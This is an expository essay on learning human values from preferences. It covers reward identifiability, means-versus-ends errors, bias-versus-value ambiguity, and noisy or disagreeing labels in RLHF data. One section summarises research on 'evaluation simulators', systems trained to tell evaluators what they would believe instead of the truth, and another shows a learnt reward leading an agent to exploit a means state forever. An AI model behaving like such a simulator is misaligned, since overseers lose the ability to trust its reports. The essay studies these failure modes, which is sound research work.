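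The two functions would then lead to different behaviour if a gate closed the path. Suppose the walker can also rest at the start for half a point per step. While the path is open, walking is better under both functions, since it is worth 9 and resting for ever is worth 5. If someone closes the gate, trying to walk leaves the walker at the start. Resting is then best under R1, but under the restricted R2 it is best to push at the gate for ever, which earns 9 points per attempt. If rewards may depend on the next state, a failed attempt earns nothing under R2, so resting is best under both functions.

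Changing the discount rate can distinguish R1 from R2 even without the restriction. If the payments in the table stay the same but γ falls to 0.5, the walk is worth 5 under R1 and still 9 under R2. If the walker can instead take 7 points at once, taking them is better under R1 and walking is better under R2, whereas at γ = 0.9 walking is better under both. An experimenter could lower the effective discount rate by raising the chance that the task stops after each step, here from 10% to 50%, provided that the walker knows about the change and has no other reason to discount the future.

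Each method assumes that the person has the same values in every setting. That is plausible for a short laboratory task, but much less plausible across settings that differ enough to be informative. Someone who pushes at a closed gate may value the attempt, or may not have noticed that the gate is closed. The experiment identifies the reward function only if we can rule out the second explanation.

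### When anticipation looks like value

Comparisons of short clips seem to offer a way around potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare clips of every kind and choose with Boltzmann noise, their choices determine the reward of every possible transition. For example, one clip might show the walker going from the start to the halfway point, and another might show it standing at the start for one step. Under R1, both clips contain a reward of 0, so a person would choose each half the time. Under R2, the first clip contains a reward of 9, so a person would almost always choose it.

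The theorem assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. A person who cares only about arriving may still prefer the clip that ends halfway, because the goal is now close. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a model in which people also count the value they expect from the clip's final state onwards. In the walker example with γ = 0.9, the halfway clip scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the standing clip scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a person would choose the halfway clip 71% of the time. R2 gives the same two scores, so these clips no longer distinguish the functions. A learner that assumes people judge only what happens in the clip will infer that getting halfway is itself worth 0.9 points more than standing still.

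Marklund and colleagues illustrate the general problem with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes the taste and chooses them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. They prove that a standard reward learner can treat every means as an end. If people compare single steps from a shared starting state, and these comparisons connect all the states, a learner with unlimited data assigns each state its expected future value plus a constant instead of its reward.

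A three-state environment shows how much harm this can do. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an unpleasant means state where it loses 1 point, reaches an end state where it gains 20, and then returns to the common state. If it leaves the common state with a probability of only 1% per step, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

| State | True reward | What the learner infers, up to a constant |
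|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 |

The learner scores the means almost as highly as the end because anyone who reaches the means is about to reach the end. But the agent can stay at the means, which earns 18.6 per step under the learnt reward, against about 0.4 for completing the cycle. It therefore stays there for ever and loses a point per step under the true reward, the worst average any policy can produce. A much smaller mistake would have the same effect. If the learner had every other reward right but gave the means 1 point instead of −1, staying would earn 1 per step and completing the cycle only about 0.21.

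Potential shaping also rewards the walker for reaching the halfway point, but it penalizes staying there. The learner in this example adds no such penalty, so an ambiguity that is harmless under potential shaping is disastrous here.

The disaster comes from a false assumption about people, and in this model the right assumption would prevent it. If V(s) is the inferred value of each state, a learner that knew the environment's dynamics could compute

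V(s) − highest expected V one step later

For the means, this is 18.6 − 19.8 = −1.2, and for the end it is 19.8 − 0 = 19.8. These are the true rewards of −1 and 20, both lowered by 0.19, which does not change the best policy. So the standard learner lost information that the comparisons did contain and that was needed to distinguish means from ends.

The calculation requires that rewards depend only on the current state, which excludes shaped rivals such as R2, and that people be right about the future. If Alice wrongly believes that a vegetable is healthy, the method will infer the wrong values, because her choice reflects a false belief as well as a value.

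It is unclear how common the problem is in practice. Marklund and colleagues note that, in early experiments in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues observed learnt reward functions that expressed expected value. But the theorem on severe harm from slightly confusing reward with value applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their formal definition of this confusion to be too strict for real settings.

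Knox and colleagues propose instead that people compare clips by regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the car hits the wall, but the second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it. In a grid-world task, the regret model predicted real people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did, and the reward functions learnt with it led to policies that served people better.

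Unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They cannot distinguish R1 from R2, because shaping leaves the regret of every action unchanged, but that ambiguity does not matter for finding the best policy. The person giving the preferences must also be able to recognise the best actions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely where people have less expertise.

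### When nobody knows how people plan

All of these results assume a particular account of how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p, the planner, turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. A pair fits the person if p(R) equals the observed policy. They assume that the learner already knows this policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

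Any reward function then belongs to some pair that fits. The proof takes one line. For any observed policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, and it can be paired with any values whatever. Applied to Alice, some of the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Values | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever pays most at once | A point for each action she in fact takes | She wants everything that she does |
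| Takes whatever pays least at once | Minus a point for each action she in fact takes | She always does what she wants least |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the values | None | She wants nothing |
| Plans with ordinary human biases | Health, taste and so on | Roughly the right account |
| The mirror image of the previous planner | The opposite of health, taste and so on | She works, imperfectly, against everything she wants |

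All five pairs predict the same actions everywhere, so watching Alice in more environments would not distinguish between them. Asking her would not either, because her answers are also behaviour. The same answers can fit a pair in which she sincerely reports her values and a pair in which she reports their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not select the right pair. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can recover the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the values, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table, so those three are among the simplest pairs that fit. The right pair and its mirror image also have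 nearly the same complexity, since a program can turn one into the other by reversing two signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair is *more* complex than the first three. They support this with evidence from psychology. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair has to specify the strength of every such bias. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, which cultures disagree about and individuals sometimes change their minds about. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against the right pair if the conjecture is true, and at best leaves it roughly tied with the first three if not.

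Pairs of nearly equal complexity can still have very different probabilities. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each additional bit of program length, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. A preference for simplicity could therefore strongly favour either the right pair or its mirror image, and which of the two has the shorter program can depend on the programming language. Given the theorem, there is no reason to expect simplicity to favour the right values.

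A learner that assumes nothing about how a person plans also cannot hedge by choosing a policy that does reasonably well whatever the person's true reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy a machine adopts, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall. Without an assumption about planning, the person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

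People nevertheless infer one another's values every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. The theorem is compatible with successful value learning, but it rules out learning values from only behaviour and a general preference for simplicity.

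### The price of an assumption

Each assumption that narrows the set of possible values causes its own kind of error when it is false.

| Assumption | What it helps to settle | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People choose optimally | Which actions are best in the observed setting | Failing to reach a goal looks like not wanting it |
| People choose better options more often, with random errors | How much better the options are | A mistake that people repeat looks like a preference |
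| People have particular known biases, such as undervaluing the distant future | Which choices reflect those biases | Biases missing from the list look like values |
| Rewards depend on states, not on the moves between them | Whether a state is a means or an end, if people's expectations are also right | Someone who values progress for its own sake gets the wrong description |

Data can rule out some of these assumptions. Observed behaviour rules out an assumed planner only if no reward function, however odd, would make the planner produce that behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, no behaviour can rule out a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, because a reward function that gives a point for each observed action will always make the planner produce the observed behaviour.

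Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how values lead to behaviour, because it would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards and better models reduced those errors. This encouraging result suggests that a partly accurate model is better than a poor one, but it doesn't show how accurate a model must be for people whose true values nobody has on record.

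Another option is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn a model of behaviour and a reward function in separate steps. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a promising method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. This starting point is a normative assumption, because it biases the learner towards roughly rational accounts of a person over accounts in which the person has the opposite values and systematically acts against them.

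When the data cannot identify which values are correct, a careful learner remains uncertain among those that fit. Adding a false assumption to get a single answer can make the learner confident in the wrong values, even with unlimited data. A team that adds such an assumption should therefore record which values fit the data without it.

### Honest answers and perfect feedback

A similar ambiguity arises for value learning in the second sense, over which disposition a system acquires from feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who want a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot check. An answer counts as honest if the system considers it the most probable.

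In one example, a system is trained to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The engineer is always right during training, so the system gets full marks whether it says what is true or what the engineer would believe. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator. The two kinds give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

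According to the paper's abstract, the main result is that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect in training. The proof constructs two goals, one satisfied by true answers and the other by answers that match the evaluator's. The same behaviour is best for both goals on every training distribution. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and a strategy that does not favour one perfectly performing agent over another may produce it.

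Honesty and simulating the evaluator produce different answers only when the evaluator is wrong, so adding those cases to training does not solve the problem. A second theorem shows that if training includes evaluator mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator, because honest answers lose marks. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a system that cannot predict them may still do best by answering honestly.

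Developers can improve on this by planting faults in code themselves, so that they know the right answer when an ordinary engineer would not. This rules out a system that simulates an ordinary engineer, but not one that simulates an engineer who knows about the planted faults. Better-informed evaluation is valuable because it reduces the number of cases in which honesty and simulation differ, but some remain as long as the system has information that no evaluator can find out.

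The theorem rules out only certainty, which ordinary learning from samples also cannot provide, since any sample may miss the rare cases that distinguish one hypothesis from another. Here, however, training contains no cases that distinguish an honest system from a dishonest one, so further perfect feedback of the same kind gives developers no new reason to think the system is honest. The theorem holds whether a training strategy produces an honest system 99.9% of the time or 1% of the time, so it does not establish how likely a dishonest result is.

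The result also depends on a condition called indifference, which the one-sentence version in the abstract omits. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Real training has an inductive bias, which may heavily favour one of them. If developers had good evidence that their method favours honest systems over equally successful simulators, neither the condition nor the conclusion would hold. The theorem provides no evidence about which of the two training favours. Honest answering might be simpler to learn, because the system already has beliefs to report, while a simulator would also need a model of the evaluator. But a system trained on human writing may already have a good model of what people would believe.

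The theorem is restricted to behaviour, so it does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools, which try to read a network's internal states, to provide feedback. Two systems that give identical answers in training might differ internally in a way that such a tool could detect. The tool would provide a new source of data, and developers would need independent evidence that it detects what the system believes rather than what the system expects an evaluator to believe.

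## Random errors in the labels

Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honesty holds even if feedback is perfect, but real reviewers misread answers, lose concentration or click on the wrong side of the screen. These mistakes are a form of label noise, and their flip rate, η, is the probability that a label is the wrong way round. In the simplest model, every pair has the same flip rate and the errors are independent, so one wrong label doesn't make another more or less likely. Noise then makes it slower to infer people's values (value learning in the first sense) but doesn't lead to the wrong answer.

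### How errors average out

In the earlier example, if reviewers never make mistakes, their judgment of a single pair in which accuracy and confidence conflict shows which of the two they want. If they do make mistakes, each such judgment only shifts the odds. Suppose they want accuracy and err with probability η = 0.3. Each choice of the accurate answer multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 (accuracy) by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each choice of the confident answer divides them by the same factor. Because reviewers choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 tend to rise as they judge more pairs.

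Averaged over right and wrong labels, each discriminating pair adds the following amount to the logarithm of the odds for the true hypothesis:

(1 − η) ln((1 − η)/η) − η ln((1 − η)/η) = (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η)

Moving from even odds to odds of 100 to 1 raises the log-odds by about 4.6, so dividing 4.6 by this average gives the number of discriminating pairs needed. Dividing again by α, the share of pairs that discriminate, gives the total number of pairs. The figures below are calculated from this formula, not measured.

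| Flip rate η | Average gain in log-odds per discriminating pair | Discriminating pairs needed for 100 to 1 | All pairs needed if one in a hundred discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 57 | 5,700 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 230 | 23,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

When η is near 0.5, halving its distance from 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to distinguish the two hypotheses. At η = 0.5, every label is a coin toss under both hypotheses, so the correct one is unidentifiable from any number of pairs.

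These are averages, so a particular sample can do better or worse. With η = 0.3, 14 discriminating pairs produce odds of at least 100 to 1 only about 58% of the time. In about 3% of samples, most of the 14 labels favour the confident answer.

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that a learner can still find a nearly correct rule if random errors flip labels at a constant rate below one half. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct a learner's training loss for such errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for preference data, where η is the error rate. It takes (1 − η) times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts η times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2η. On average, this equals the loss that clean labels would have given. But dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies chance fluctuations, fivefold at η = 0.4,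 and the correction is undefined at η = 0.5 because the divisor is zero.

Label noise also prolongs the effect of a learner's inductive bias. In the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the learner favours a simple but wrong solution until the data outweigh that solution's advantage in simplicity. If the advantage is Δλ = 10 and one pair in a thousand distinguishes the wrong solution from the correct one, this takes about 63,000 pairs at η = 0.1 and about 379,000 at η = 0.3. The larger sample contains several hundred distinguishing pairs, although 14 would be enough on average for a learner that started with even odds between the two solutions.

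### What flips do to the scores

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show what uniform flips do to a reward model in the limit of unlimited data. If people would prefer answer A with probability p in the absence of flips, the model learns the probability

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

This probability is closer to one half than p is, but it stays on the same side of one half as p as long as η is below 0.5. The better answer still gets the higher score, but the gap between the scores shrinks. The table gives the effect for η = 0.2, calculated from this formula and the Bradley-Terry model.

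| True gap in points | Better answer wins, without flips | Better answer wins, with flips | Gap that the model infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 1.39 |

A ten-point gap looks only 2.4 times as large as a one-point gap, because a fifth of the labels are wrong however obvious the choice is. This is harmless if a company only wants to rank answers, but it can change decisions under risk. A 20% chance of gaining ten points is worth two points, which is better than one point for certain. With the inferred gaps, the chance is worth only 0.28 points and the certain gain is worth 0.57, so a machine that relied on them would choose the certain gain.

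Anyone who knows η can reverse the distortion, but η can't be observed directly. Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune and prove that their corrected loss still has the right optimum if the setting is too high. But their analysis assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better, so the guarantee covers which answer is better but not how much better it is. If people's preferences are themselves probabilistic, assuming too much noise would exaggerate the gaps between answers.

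Estimates of the noise in real datasets differ widely. Wang and colleagues cite a usual range of 20% to 40%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy, while Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, suggests 10% to 15%. By the formula above, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes three or four discriminating pairs at the flip rates Wu suggests, and 47 at a flip rate of 39%.

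The estimates may differ partly because they count different things as noise. Wang and colleagues attribute noisy labels to carelessness, lack of knowledge and social bias, but only carelessness plausibly produces errors at the same rate on every pair. Some apparent errors may be honest disagreement between people, which a flip rate doesn't describe. Asking the same people twice is one way to avoid that confusion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time, which would fit a flip rate of 20% if their errors were independent.

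### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested reward models by flipping the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. He trained two models on each version, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 2 billion, and repeated the training with several random seeds. Both models were small by current standards.

The results broadly fit the theory. On held-out pairs with unaltered labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average score gap between the preferred answer and the other one shrank much faster. According to a fitted curve, the gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula above predicts 25%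 for small gaps.

A team that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of information. It also can't count on reviewers to notice wrong labels. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to explain their choices, but on some trials showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They did not point out 91% of these swaps. The rate may differ on the many platforms that keep both answers on the screen.

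Noise also made Wu's reward models rely more on a shortcut, answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. The flips were random, so they can't have taught the models to favour long answers. More likely, they weakened the evidence in the labels, which gave more influence to the learner's inductive bias or to a weak preference for length already in the data.

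Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. Picking the best of 64 raised this score by 0.335 when the reward model was trained without added flips, but left it unchanged when half the labels were flipped, which made them random. Every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a rising reward score is not evidence that the labels were good.

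Another experiment shows that reward models can learn even when most of their training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on data in which researchers had replaced some or all of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on one benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. If there are only two options, a random label is right about half the time, so randomising three quarters of the labels would correspond to a flip rate of about 38%.

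The effect on a language model's own behaviour (value learning in the second sense) can be larger. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained by DPO with 10% of the labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on the clean labels, and 34.5% with 30% flipped. The paper's own method beat the clean-label model even with flipped labels, winning 53% to 55% of comparisons, so part of its advantage must come from something other than repairing errors.

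### When errors carry information

Random errors can reveal how much better one option is, as in the earlier example of tea and coffee. The theorem on clips by Skalse and colleagues relies on this, so it has no equivalent for noiseless comparisons. It assumes Boltzmann noise, meaning that mistakes are more common the closer two options are in value.

Suppose each clip shows one of three outcomes, worth 1, 2 and 10 points. Someone who never errs always picks the better outcome, and would make the same choices if the values were 1, 9 and 10. The difference matters when a machine must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5.5 points on average, so it is the better choice if the middle outcome is worth 2 points, but not if the middle outcome is worth 9.

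If people's choices have Boltzmann noise, how often they make mistakes shows how much they value the middle outcome. If it is worth 2 points, they choose it over the worst outcome 73% of the time, and if it is worth 9, they almost always do. A few dozen repetitions would usually be enough to tell these two values apart.

Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons without noise never determine the scale of the rewards, and that in some environments they can't rule out any change that preserves the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by the sum of rewards, even error-free preferences may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

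The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing exactly how errors arise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Not knowing how reliable people are overall does little harm, because it only rescales all the rewards by the same factor, but not knowing how their reliability varies does more. If reviewers read medical answers carefully and skim recipes, they will make fewer mistakes on the medical answers. A learner that assumes constant care will then infer that the reviewers value differences between medical answers more than differences between recipes. Ordinary slips cause trouble too, since they made a ten-point gap look only slightly larger than a two-point gap in the table for η = 0.2.

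The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows the exact frequency of each choice. Under Boltzmann noise, people pick the worse option about once in 22,000 choices if the gap is ten points and about once in 163,000 if it is twelve. Nobody will collect enough repetitions of one pair to tell these rates apart. In practice, teams often collect a single label per pair, so a reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs, and its inductive bias affects which pairs count as similar.

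### Errors that depend on the pair

The rate of Boltzmann errors depends on the pair being compared, but these errors are harmless to a learner that models them correctly, because labellers still choose the better option in each pair more than half the time. Averaging fails when errors favour a particular kind of answer and the learner doesn't allow for it. More labels then make the learner more certain of a target that combines people's values with their mistakes.

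Suppose that reviewers in the running example want accuracy and mislabel only 5% of ordinary pairs. But when accuracy and confidence conflict, they have trouble checking the facts and choose the confident answer 60% of the time. If one pair in a hundred is of this kind, the overall flip rate is below 6%, which looks good. Yet a learner that assumes a 5% flip rate for every pair will, on average, reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis after about eight such pairs.

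*Checking the Checkers* (2026) draws a similar distinction for automatic verifiers, programs that reward a model's answers during training. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format. A model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. If a verifier passes one in ten wrong answers at random, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. But if it passes every wrong answer that contains a certain keyword, training will reward the model for using that keyword.

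Many things could trigger labelling errors in human preference data. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government site where people compare language models, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or delivered faster, even if the information is no better. It doesn't measure these effects. It also points out that bias towards a style is hard to separate from a real preference for it, which makes it hard to tell which labels are errors.

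Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested how much such errors matter. They estimated a flip probability for each pair of answers from features such as answer length, and reversed the label of every pair above a threshold. They adjusted this rule to reverse a chosen share of the labels, trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with DPO, and used clean labels to measure how often it favoured the better answer.

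| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 58.6% |

In HH_Golden, the better answer is usually much better, so a model trained on clean labels makes almost no mistakes. A model that learnt to pick the worse answer on exactly the kinds of pairs whose labels Xu and colleagues had reversed would score about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The actual scores are close to these figures, which suggests that the model learnt the errors as if they were preferences. Accuracy fell much more than in Wu's experiment with random flips, but the two experiments used different models, data and training methods, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

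Larger models also did worse with noisy labels. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels reversed, DPO reached 65% accuracy with Llama 3.1-8B and 62% with Mistral-7B. The noise had a less consistent effect on the text that models generated. On HH_Golden, the small model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 87% with clean labels to 27% with 40% reversed, but on UltraFeedback it fell only from 67% to 64%.

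With 40% of the labels reversed, a correction designed for uniform flips scored 48% on UltraFeedback and 57% on HH_Golden, slightly worse than plain DPO on both. Xu and colleagues' own method estimates which pairs are likely to be wrong, and it scored 71% and 99%. The test favoured their method, which looked for errors related to length, because the simulated errors depended on length.

The method also needs an assumption that can't be derived from the labels. If every label on long answers is reversed, the data fit two explanations equally well. Reviewers may misjudge long answers, or their preferences may really be different for long answers. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a person's values and biases. Xu and colleagues' guarantees reflect this ambiguity, since their method finds the right preferences if its model of the errors is accurate, and finds the errors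 if its model of the preferences is accurate.

The harm also depends on which pairs the errors affect. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gap or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs left almost no signal, and the smaller model then disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs. When Wu reversed the clear pairs instead, the two disagreed on only 23%. Wu thinks reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. If so, human labeling errors could be especially harmful, because people are likely to make most of them on close pairs.

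### Errors that depend on the rater's condition

Fatigue and time pressure can also affect labels. If tired reviewers click at random, they only raise the flip rate, and more labels will make up for it. But Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people under time pressure may rely on rules of thumb or superficial features instead of evaluating answers carefully. If hurried reviewers all favour the answer that sounds surer, they share the same bias, and more labels won't remove it.

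Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple model of this. Let p₀ be the probability that raters in their normal state prefer one answer, δ the change in that probability when they are under strain, and f the share of labels they give under strain. The average preference in the data is then

p₀ + fδ

More labels give a more precise estimate of this sum but do not remove fδ. Suppose that, on discriminating pairs, reviewers who want accuracy choose the accurate answer 70% of the time when rested and 40% when tired. If they give half their labels when tired, they still choose the accurate answer 55% of the time overall. If they give more than two thirds of their labels when tired, they choose the confident answer more often than the accurate one, and a larger sample only makes that result more certain.

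Later training can amplify even a small shift in preferences. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, whose preferences shift by 15 percentage points. This moves an evenly balanced choice from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward between the two answers. Developers usually penalise a language model for departing from its starting point. If the strength of this penalty is λ, the best policy in theory multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ = 0.1.

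Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the average shift, which would remain even if every rater worked alone.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and their numbers are illustrations, not measurements. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that give immediate and unconditional emotional support. The evidence that data workers are under this strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and much less from ranking chatbot answers.

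One proposed test is to check whether models give unusually strong emotional validation when answering distressed users but not when answering neutral questions. Outsiders can run it on public models, but a positive result would be weak evidence, because a company might have trained its model to respond that way on purpose. A more direct test would be to check whether individual raters increasingly prefer such answers as they see more distressing material. This would require separating the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks raters receive, using records of each rater's work that are not public.

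## Labels that conflict because people or instructions disagree

Reviewers can also give opposite labels to the same pair without anyone being tired, hurried or mistaken. Suppose a company wants to infer what people value (value learning in the first sense) and shows many people the same two answers. Of these people, 60% choose answer A and 40% choose answer B. A learner that treats all disagreement as error will infer that everyone prefers A and that 40% of the labels are wrong. But the same split would arise if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. It would also arise if 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random, because half of them would pick A.

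Each explanation for a split in the labels implies a different learning target. If the split comes from errors, there is one shared preference to recover. If it comes from two groups with different preferences, there are two to recover, and a single score per answer cannot represent both. If most people have no preference, their labels on this question contain no information about their values.

### One split, three readings

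*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these readings, however many labels a company collects. The paper describes each question by three numbers, μ, α and τ. μ is the share of people who choose A minus the share who choose B, here 0.2. α is the probability that a person has no preference between the answers. τ measures persistent disagreement, and is the variance across people of the difference between a person's probability of choosing A and their probability of choosing B.

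Anonymous labels determine μ, but they fit every combination of the other two numbers that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With a 60/40 split, α could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

Two changes to the questionnaire would remove the ambiguity. Asking the same person twice determines τ, because

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ/2

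Letting people decline to choose determines α. The table shows both applied to the 60/40 split. Two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time in every row.

| What lies behind the split | How often people contradict themselves when asked twice | How many decline to choose | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and 40% of labels are random errors | 48% | 0% | Average out the errors |
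| 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, with no errors | 0% | 0% | Serve the groups differently, or decide whose preference counts |
| 20% prefer A and 80% have no preference | 40% | 80% | Ask something else, or leave the question open |

The method assumes that, apart from the effect of a person's stable dispositions, their two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer, they will look more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues warn that τ covers any stable difference between people, including different readings of the instructions, so someone who makes the same mistake every time would count as having a different preference.

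A single question could require many labels. If α and τ are each at least 0.1 away from the threshold for action, Saravanan and colleagues' formula requires about 960 labels that allow abstention, 15,300 repeated pairs or 61,300 anonymous labels to guarantee the right response 95% of the time. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer were enough in their simulations. Even so, a real team would usually have to pool labels from similar questions.

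### How much disagreement is systematic

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. It separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, but establishing how much of each a real dataset contains is harder.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. It counted a pair as divided if people favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

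The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. They concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced over 75% of the disagreements. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Length was a factor in 38% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other faults in the answers, which some people may have missed, were a factor in 14% and 24% respectively.

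This is good evidence that not all disagreement comes from carelessness. It is weaker evidence of settled differences in taste, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers. A person might choose the short answer because they always prefer short answers or because they were in a hurry.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring systematic disagreement. Three certified psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 language model responses to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rubric's eight factors. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

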